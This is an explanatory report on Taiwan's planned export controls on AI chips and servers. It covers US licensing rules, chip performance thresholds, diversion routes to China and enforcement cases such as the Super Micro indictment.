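# Taiwan's planned export controls on AI chips and the diversion of AI servers to China

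## How AI servers are made in Taiwan and how export controls work

An AI server is a computer for training and running artificial intelligence models. It holds several AI chips, usually eight, along with memory, networking and cooling, and a large data centre contains thousands of these servers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese companies assemble most of the servers. Since 2022 the United States has banned the sale of the more powerful chips and servers to China without a US licence. Taiwan has no matching rule. A trader in Taipei who ships a restricted server to an ordinary company in Shanghai may be breaking US law, but the shipment itself is not a crime in Taiwan. Taiwanese officials can warn the seller, and prosecutors can look for another offence to charge, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align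 with US* (2026). Taiwan's first known arrests of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, were on a charge of falsifying documents.

Taiwan's government plans to put AI servers and advanced chips on its own list of controlled exports, with prison terms for anyone who ships them illegally. The controls would have to work through the companies that make, sell and ship the goods, which differ a good deal in what they own and what they know about the buyer.

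### From a chip design in California to a data centre

Production of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips begins in California, where Nvidia designs the chip. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it orders the chips from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC spends months building up the circuits on silicon wafers, which are discs thirty centimetres across. The bare chips then need packaging, which is demanding for AI chips. In TSMC's CoWoS method, machines mount the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon so that data can pass between them quickly. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its monthly capacity for this step to 125,000 wafers.

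The packaged chips go to a server maker. The industry numbers the stages of assembly, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) mentions three of them. At L6, the server maker fits the chips to circuit boards. At L10, it puts the boards into a case with memory, power supply and cooling to make a working server. At L11, it wires several servers into a rack. Some server makers, called original design manufacturers (ODMs), build machines for other companies to operate or to sell under their own names. Others have their own brands, such as Gigabyte and Asustek in Taiwan and Super Micro in the United States. Big cloud companies can order directly from the manufacturer, while smaller buyers tend to go through a distributor or reseller, which arranges shipment to the end user, the organisation that will operate the server.

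| Stage | Who owns the goods | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design (Nvidia, US) | Nvidia owns the design; there are no goods yet | Nvidia, for its largest customers |
| Fabrication and packaging (TSMC, Taiwan) | TSMC, until it delivers to Nvidia | TSMC knows Nvidia, and seldom anyone further on |
| Board and server assembly (Taiwanese server maker) | Usually the server maker, or the brand that ordered the machine | The server maker, if the end user ordered direct; otherwise it knows a brand or a distributor |
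| Sale and shipment (distributor) | The distributor, then any reseller | The distributor or reseller, if it has checked |
| Operation (data centre) | The end user | The end user |

Under some contracts, a cloud company buys the chips itself and hands them to an assembler. The freight forwarder moves the servers but never owns them, and it sees only the consignee named in the paperwork.

NVIDIA's *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2026, lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers, so many of the firms that pay Nvidia will never run the chips. Its engineers also advise cloud companies before a sale, so it knows some end users well even when they buy through another firm. A customer who wants a few dozen servers from a distributor gets little or none of this attention. Overall, Nvidia has only an approximate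 picture of where its chips end up. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, estimates that 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers traces back to end customers in the US and Europe. The remaining 24% went elsewhere, which is no sign of wrongdoing. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia announced that it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

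In an export permit system, the exporter answers the government's questions. For AI servers made in Taiwan, the exporter is normally the server maker or the distributor, and either may be two sales away from the data centre that uses the servers.

### Taiwan's share of the chips and the servers

The usual figure for chips is 90%, which DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives as TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips. The article also puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor output in 2025 at nearly two-thirds. TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. That share is lower because the contract market also includes old and simple chips.

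Both figures measure a company's share, and TSMC has factories abroad. Taiwanese export controls apply only to goods that leave Taiwan, so the location of production matters more. TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68% of the world's advanced capacity in 2023 and forecast 60% for 2027, according to Semiconductor Digest. "Advanced" here includes the 16-nanometre generation and everything newer, so it covers much more than AI chips, which come from the newest production lines. Even so, the forecast is probably right that Taiwan's share will fall. TrendForce expects the US share of advanced capacity to reach about 28% by 2030, according to SemiMedia.

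Taiwan's share of AI server assembly is harder to determine. Taiwan's economy ministry said in March 2024 that Taiwanese manufacturers shipped more than 90% of the world's AI servers, according to Chuang and Ke in *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA*. That figure is old for such a fast-changing market, and it doesn't show how much assembly happens in Taiwan, because it includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble abroad, such as in Mexico. Trade statistics give some idea. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported goods worth $574.3 billion from January to August 2026, and that data-processing machines, the customs category that includes servers, made up 33.5% of that. This is about $192 billion in eight months, nearly all of it presumably lawful trade that a new permit system would have to let through without long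 delays.

The later stages of assembly are moving abroad. Lin Bo-chi of the Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute, a Taiwanese research body, told reporters in September 2026 that boards for AI chips would probably still be made in Taiwan, near TSMC, while server assembly and rack integration would more often be done overseas. Lin saw little point in building racks in Taiwan and shipping them abroad, Focus Taiwan reported, because the island lacks comparable demand for computing capacity. The institute forecasts worldwide shipments of 5.4 million AI servers in 2027, up 17.8%, which implies about 4.6 million in 2026. It expects the value of production in Taiwan to grow even as the island's share falls. The new plants are in the US, Mexico and Southeast Asia. Taiwanese suppliers are also investing in China, but Lee (2026), in *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint*, found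 that the money goes mainly into components and much less into whole systems.

A control list that named only finished servers would therefore cover less of the trade each year. If the list also named chips and boards, it would still cover servers assembled in Mexico, because it would apply when their boards left Taiwan. At that point, however, the exporter may not yet know who will buy the servers.

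### Licences, end-user statements and diversion

An export control bars certain goods from leaving a country without the government's permission. States use export controls mostly for weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have a military use. In November 2025, Taiwan's economy ministry proposed adding quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment to its dual-use list, citing its duty to stop the spread of weapons (The Japan Times, 2025).

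A government can control exports by listing goods or by listing recipients. Exporters need permission to send listed goods to any customer, or to send any goods to a listed recipient. Taiwan and the US both call the list of recipients an entity list. In June 2025, Taiwan added two Chinese companies, the electronics group Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, to its list. Taiwanese firms now need approval before exporting any product to either, according to The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). Neither kind of control applies in Taiwan to an AI server sent to another Chinese company, because the government has listed neither the server nor the buyer.

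The permission, called an export licence, normally covers one transaction and states the product, quantity, recipient and use. The US government issues US licences and Taiwan's government issues Taiwanese permits, and an exporter that holds one may still need the other.

Officials deciding on an application need to know who will operate the goods. Their main evidence is often an end-user statement, a signed declaration in which the buyer names the organisation that will use the goods, the place and the purpose, and usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. The buyer has an interest in getting approval, and a shell company can sign a statement as easily as a university can. The exporter wants the sale, so it has little reason to investigate. The statement's reliability depends on whether somebody checks that the data centre exists, has enough electricity for the machines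 ordered, and still has them a year later.

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Most of it is legitimate. A server bound for a hospital in Frankfurt, for example, may change planes in Dubai because the cargo flight stops there. Diversion is the delivery of controlled goods to a user or country other than the one the exporter declared or the government permitted. It often involves transshipment, because a stop in a third country gives the goods new papers and a harmless-looking destination. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with using false paperwork to send 74 servers with B300 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Diversion can also happen without a detour or an initial lie. A genuine buyer in Malaysia can take delivery, run the servers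 for some months and then sell them on.

Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres in third countries, often in Southeast Asia, in what Hürriyet Daily News describes as a large grey market. This falls outside the definition of diversion because the hardware stays where the exporter declared it would be, even though a Chinese company can use the chips. Controls on shipments from Taiwan can do little about this unless the permits also restrict what operators may do with the servers.

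### Why the US restricts AI chips and why Beijing objects

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, introduced the first broad restrictions on AI chips for China in October 2022. The Straits Times reported that the purpose was to keep Beijing from using advanced Nvidia processors to gain a military edge. BIS cited the use of such chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military planning, and conduct surveillance that violates human rights. Washington tightened the rules in later years, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

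The restrictions cover all of China because AI chips are general-purpose. The same chip can train a translation program or a system that picks out targets in satellite images, and a seller cannot tell from the order how the buyer will use it. US officials also cannot readily inspect a data centre in China after the sale. The US government therefore concludes that a ban limited to the Chinese army and its known suppliers would fail, because a civilian company could buy the chips and share them.

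Beijing answers that almost any modern technology has some military use, so if a remote possibility of such use is enough, "national security" can justify blocking whatever a rival country needs to grow. Chinese officials say the real aim is to hold back China's growth, and that the US is abusing export controls to preserve its lead in technology. They also object that the US claims the right to forbid sales between Taiwanese and Chinese companies, with no American party involved, because the goods rely on American technology. In December 2022 China challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization, arguing that they break international trade rules. The US replied that every member decides for itself what its security requires.

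China's strongest argument is that the rules harm civilian buyers. Many of the blocked sales would have been for ordinary commercial use, and buyers lose out even if they have no connection to the army. The argument is weaker on practicality, because it doesn't include a way for Washington to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Anyone who thinks such a check is feasible will find the blanket rule excessive. If no check is feasible, the only alternative to the rule is unrestricted sales.

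A Taiwanese export control would add another dispute, over Taiwan's status. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China's territory and denies that the authorities there are the government of a state. Taipei, which has its own elected government, courts and customs service, rejects the claim. When news of the plan appeared in June 2026, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office treated the plan as a domestic offence. He accused Taiwan's ruling party of pursuing economic separation from the mainland out of a "secessionist agenda", according to *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua reprinted by Taiwan Sun. An expert quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) called the party a pawn of Washington and warned that the policy would hollow out the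 island's industry.

### The position in early December 2026

In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the control list and that sending them to China in violation of the controls would be a crime. He did not say when, according to the Taipei daily Liberty Times (自由時報) in *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The maximum penalty would be five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung tied the plan to Taiwan's promises in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed with the US in February. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that in November the ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American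 technology.

In its next public statement, on 6 December, the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", but it gave no details and still named no date on which the control would begin. Stan adds that the ministry was discussing the plans with companies and had held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses to follow Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check who their customers are.

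## What US rules require of an AI server leaving Taiwan

A Taiwanese distributor with an order for a B300 server has five questions to answer under US law. Do US rules cover the server, even though Taiwanese companies made it? Are its chips powerful enough to be controlled? Which country is it going to? Who will use it, and which company owns that user? If the sale needs a US licence, will BIS grant one? These questions come from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to the goods wherever they are, so a trader with no American owner, office or staff can break them.

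US regulations distinguish three kinds of transaction. An export is a shipment from the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS treats shipments that originate abroad in much the same way. An in-country transfer is a change of hands within a foreign country. Licence requirements for AI chips generally cover all three, so a Malaysian buyer who resells a server to a neighbour may also need a licence. However, Washington's main concession on sales to China covers only exports from the United States.

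### How a Taiwanese server becomes subject to US rules

Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to US rules if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule, including ones for satellites, military goods, Russia and named companies. AI chips fall under paragraph (h), the advanced computing version, which applies to goods that meet both a product test and a destination test.

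The product test covers how the item was made and what it is. An item can meet the first half in two ways. One is to be the "direct product" of controlled technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines this as the immediate product of using that technology or software. The technology must fall in one of about twenty listed categories, mostly in electronics, computing, telecommunications and encryption. Nvidia's chip designs are the obvious candidate.

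An item also qualifies if it comes from a plant outside the United States and the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine made with that technology or software is enough. TSMC's advanced lines depend on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA, so a chip from those lines would qualify even if a company in Europe or China had designed it.

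The second half of the product test requires the item to fall under certain entries of the US control list. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips above a performance threshold, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some servers fall under another entry because of a different feature, usually encryption. If such a server also meets the AI thresholds, its entry number ends in ".z", and the rule covers it too.

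The destination test has changed since 2024. Under the November 2024 wording, the test was met if the seller knew that the goods were going to a country in BIS's group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries, including China. The test also covered chips going into computers bound for countries in these groups, so a seller could not avoid the rule by shipping servers instead of chips.

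In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the list of countries with the words "any location worldwide" as part of its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure how much of it still applied. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the rule but kept the worldwide scope of paragraph (h), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters who rely on the 2024 wording will therefore misjudge which destinations the paragraph covers.

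Malaysia is in none of the three groups, so the old wording did not cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to an ordinary Malaysian company. A US licence requirement for Malaysia would have had little effect on such sales. Under the wider scope, the same chip is now subject to US rules wherever it goes.

Many shipments that are subject to US rules need no licence. Whether one is needed depends on the product's classification, its destination and its user. A server maker that doesn't know how its supplier produced a part can ask for a certificate stating that the part would be subject to US rules. BIS provides a model certificate but does not require one, and it warns that a certificate is only one part of the exporter's checks.

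The regulations also define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer knowledge when a seller has deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor who never asks why a small trading company wants forty servers would struggle to plead ignorance later.

### Total processing performance, worked for two chips

BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits it uses for each number, because shorter numbers take less work. The formula puts fast, coarse arithmetic and slow, precise arithmetic on one scale:

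TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

In the regulation, this is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps, since each step contains two operations. Manufacturers' figures normally include both already. If a chip's result varies with bit length, the highest one applies. The count must also assume that the chip does all the arithmetic. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which is valid only when half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

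Nvidia's H200, introduced in 2023, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The newer B300 has its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip machine work out to roughly 13,500 trillion operations per second per chip, and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of about 54,000. This is the figure that counts, because the 8-bit result is lower, at about 36,000.

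| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,307 | 16 | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 13,500 | 4 | about 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, and the B300's is about eleven times. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the top tier if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could stay below 4,800 by making small chips, and a buyer could wire many of them together. A second tier covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

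These thresholds date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its original October 2022 controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 test also covered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power of its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. It sold them lawfully in China until BIS changed the test.

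The test applies to each chip in a server separately. A server with eight B300s is controlled because even one B300 is well over the limit. Exporters of current AI servers will seldom need to do the calculation to answer the second question.

### Where the server is going

Sales to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries in the three groups need a US licence, except sales to close partners that BIS has exempted. Until November 2026, most of Southeast Asia was outside these groups, so a Taiwanese company could send B300 servers to an ordinary customer in Malaysia without a US licence.

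BIS closed that route with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the rule requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for US licences. Those are the right countries, but the article is imprecise about who must apply. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places the restricted data centres in countries under arms embargoes.

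The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two licence requirements. The first applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so a distributor in Taipei needs a licence for a sale to Kuala Lumpur. The bureau chose these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting other officials. The second requirement depends on who rents computing power from a data centre, and it applies to data centres in any country.

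The five-country licence requirement has one large exemption, for chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft or Amazon can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian, Japanese or Taiwanese company needs one for the same machines.

The rule's summary refers only to "advanced semiconductors", but its detailed part refers to advanced items more generally. Morrison Foerster read the five-country requirement as covering advanced computing items and related software and technology, which would include complete servers. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, as its general term instead of "AI", following an executive order.

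Taiwan's industry is moving server assembly to Southeast Asia, among other places. Boards sent from Taiwan to a Thai or Malaysian plant now go to a destination that requires a licence, before any data centre has bought them. BIS kept an existing licence exception for manufacturing advanced computing goods, which will presumably cover much of this trade, but each company has to check that it meets the conditions. BIS also allowed a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already in transit.

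Japan is not one of the five. A server declared for a Japanese company in Osaka still needs no US licence based on its destination, which gives smugglers a reason to prefer such addresses. In the Keelung case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that servers took a detour through Japan.

### Who will use it, and who owns the user

The fourth question also applies to shipments outside China, because a licence is required for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company operates. A Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Tokyo needs a licence for a B300 server just as its parent in Beijing does. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance that repeats this requirement. The requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to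 enforce that rule did not affect it. CM Trade Law advises exporters to identify each customer's ultimate beneficial owner, the person or company at the top of the chain of ownership, and not to rely only on the name on the order form.

The US entity list also restricts sales to named companies, but a listed company can try to buy through an unlisted affiliate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule extending the restrictions to certain affiliates, then suspended it for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it, so anyone selling to a part-owned subsidiary of a listed company would need to check whether the rule is in force before shipping. For AI chips, the headquarters test covers many of the same buyers anyway.

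For years, the weak point in this scheme was computing power rented in third countries. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The customer received the results of calculations, and BIS did not consider anything that crossed a border to be an export.

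The November rule changes this by controlling the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the limit. With B300s, 28 servers are enough. Large training projects use many times that many chips, so the limit leaves room for little beyond modest commercial customers.

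Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings, because facilities that share resources as one networked system count together. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of controlled American content does not apply. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so on 19 November must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies.

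BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because it judges that they pose less of a threat to national security. The exemption is commercially important, but it depends on data-centre operators knowing what their customers are computing, since the same rented chips can be used to rank videos or train a language model.

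The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the new control as a logical extension of the old ones. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal "contestable", and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a decent argument that they were following its advice. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the limit and the method of adding up linked sites may still change.

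The tests so far give these answers for a B300 server leaving Taiwan, assuming that no party is on the US entity list:

| Buyer and place of use | US licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | Neither the place nor the owner triggers the rule |
| German data centre renting large volumes to a Chinese company | Yes, if the seller knows | Remote access above the limit |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report | Exemption for US headquarters |
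| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | One of the five countries |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes | Headquarters of the parent |
| Any company in Shanghai | Yes | Destination |

The first two rows have the same goods, address and direct buyer, and differ only in a rental contract that a Taiwanese exporter may never see.

### Which chips BIS will license for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell controlled AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would almost certainly reject them. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and the comparable AMD MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026.

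The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lifts the presumption of denial only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. The MI325X is just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B300 far exceeds both, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

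Chips below the limits get case-by-case review, so officials consider each application on its merits and may still refuse it. The applicant must certify that a long list of conditions is met, some of which protect American customers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, supplies there must be sufficient, and production for China must not take foundry capacity from chips for US users. Total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured by TPP. If US customers have received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau together can receive at most 200,000.

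The conditions also bar military and intelligence users and weapons programmes from receiving the chips or using them over a network. The buyer must describe its physical security and its procedures for checking customers. If it rents out computing power, its application must list intended remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and it may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without permission. Like the end-user statements in any export permit system, these promises are hard to check, because US officials have few ways to see who logs in once the machines are running in a Chinese data centre.

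A laboratory located and headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must also test samples from every shipment before it leaves. This is a much firmer check than a signed promise, but it verifies only the chip's performance, not anything about the user.

The case-by-case policy covers "exports from the United States". For reexports, including shipments that start abroad, BIS kept the presumption of denial even when the chip is below both limits. A Taiwanese server maker that applies to ship H200 servers directly from Taoyuan to Shanghai should therefore expect a refusal. The same chips can go to the United States, pass the laboratory test and continue to China under a licence. Taiwanese customs would record the first leg as an ordinary export to the United States. This route also exposes the chips to US tariffs. Those tariffs rose at the same time for semiconductors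 with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The policy leaves a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia worse off than its parent, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned users outside China. But BIS reviews applications under the new data-centre control case by case, so a Malaysian operator that wants to rent capacity to the same Chinese company has some chance of approval.

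BIS expected the January policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. One licence can cover thousands of chips, so these few decisions would apply to a very large amount of hardware.

### Enforcement outside the United States

A licence requirement has little effect on a trader who doesn't apply for one. BIS's first tool in those cases is the end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer before or after delivery to confirm that the goods are at the documented location and being used as the buyer promised. BIS has few officers abroad, and they need the host government's consent. To put pressure on reluctant governments, BIS adopted a two-step policy in October 2022. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes purchases harder. After another 60 days, it begins the process of moving the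 buyer to the Entity List.

BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal prosecution. The maximum for each violation is several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and even a small order of AI servers can make the second figure larger. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. That case involved another version of the foreign direct product rule, and it shows that BIS can collect a very large penalty over goods made outside the United States. But BIS could pursue Seagate's Californian company, whereas a Taipei trading firm with no American assets could ignore a fine.

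Cutting off supplies works better against such a firm. BIS can place a foreign company on the entity list or issue a temporary order that forbids others to send it goods covered by US export controls. Nvidia and its distributors will then refuse to deal with it. Losing all future Nvidia products would ruin an established server maker, but it would hurt a smuggler much less, because a smuggler can register a new company under a new name in a few days.

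In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Taiwan is not among the five countries singled out so far.

The US Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act, which carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server brand Super Micro: a co-founder, a sales manager at its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that served as a front for buyers in China. According to the indictment, that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went on to China in a few weeks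 of spring 2025. The servers allegedly passed through Taiwan on the way. Prosecutors also allege that the group set out thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

An indictment is only an accusation, and Super Micro was not a defendant. If the account of the dummy servers is true, it exposes a serious weakness in end-use checks, because an inspector learns very little by counting servers in a warehouse. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who checked serial numbers or asked the operator to run the machines.

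The inquiries into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, are at an earlier stage. The company separated from a Chinese games business in 2023 and became a very large buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials have looked into whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export rules, and Singapore police opened their own inquiry. Nvidia has said its checks found no diversion. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

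None of this proves that Megaspeed broke the law. Moving chips from Singapore or Malaysia to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but according to BIS's published advice, renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was generally outside the regulations until November 2026. Large purchases and Chinese customers are consistent with either activity.

US officials cannot arrest suspects, search offices, seize servers or order banks to hand over records in Taiwan. They can inspect a warehouse there only if Taiwan's authorities and usually the owner agree. The US and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations and no extradition treaty, although a 2002 agreement between their representative offices lets them help each other with evidence in criminal cases. When US prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, they had two of the accused in custody, but the sales manager from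 the Taiwan office was still at large.

The US government therefore depends heavily on companies that need its goodwill. Nvidia's review of its shipments in Taiwan, for example, can cover sales records that US officials could not demand from a distributor in Taipei. But a supplier can only refuse future orders. If BIS learns that servers are waiting at Taoyuan airport for a flight to Hong Kong, it needs Taiwanese officials to stop them, and those officials need grounds to do so under Taiwanese law.

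## What Taiwan's law covers today and what the government plans to add

Taiwanese customs officers can stop a shipment of AI servers that lacks a required Taiwanese permit. The exporter may also face prison, depending on where the goods are going. Both rules come from the *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2019, official English version), a 1993 statute that the legislature last amended in 2019. The legislature left most of the detail to the ministry, including which goods and destinations the rules cover.

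### When an exporter needs a Taiwanese permit

Exports from Taiwan are unrestricted by default. Article 11 lets the government make exceptions on several grounds, including trade agreements, national defence, public security and "policy", a term that could cover almost anything. Under Article 13, exporters of strategic high-tech goods must get permission and truthfully declare the end user and intended use. The ministry decides which goods count and publishes the strategic high-tech commodities list in the government gazette and on its website.

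Taiwan wrote little of that list itself. Governments coordinate their lists of dual-use goods through four international groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan belongs to none of them but follows their lists, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, and in January 2009 it adopted the European Union's lists of dual-use and military goods. The dual-use list had no separate entry for AI servers, but it covered computers above a certain speed and equipment with strong encryption, so customs could demand a permit for some AI servers long before the current plan.

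These older entries are poorly suited to AI servers. The computer entry measures speed with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations, but AI software mostly uses much shorter ones. Nvidia gave up nearly all of the B300's 64-bit speed to make 4-bit arithmetic faster. By the old measure, a B300 server is slower than an H200 server, although its TPP is more than three times as high. Whether a B300 server needs a permit may depend on its encryption features.

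An exporter also needs a permit to sell to anyone on Taiwan's entity list. According to BIS, Taiwan has had a "catch-all" control since January 2004, meant to strengthen checks on end uses and end users. Controls of this type normally let officials require a permit for an unlisted product if they suspect the buyer wants it for weapons, so they do little to stop a server from going to an ordinary internet company in Hangzhou.

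The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) set out the procedure. The applicant submits transaction documents and an assurance about the end use, which can come from either the importing country's government or the buyer. Exporters must keep their records for five years and, on request, hand over documents showing where the goods ended up. This duty could help against diversion, because officials can question a sale long after the servers have left. It currently covers an AI server only if the server meets one of the older entries or the buyer is on the entity list.

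### Why sending an AI server to China is not a crime

The Foreign Trade Act has different penalties for different destinations:

| Breach | Article | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sending strategic high-tech goods to a "restricted region" without a permit | 27, 27-1 | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both; also a trading ban of one month to one year, or loss of the trading registration |
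| Sending them anywhere else without a permit | 27-2 | A fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading ban, or loss of registration |
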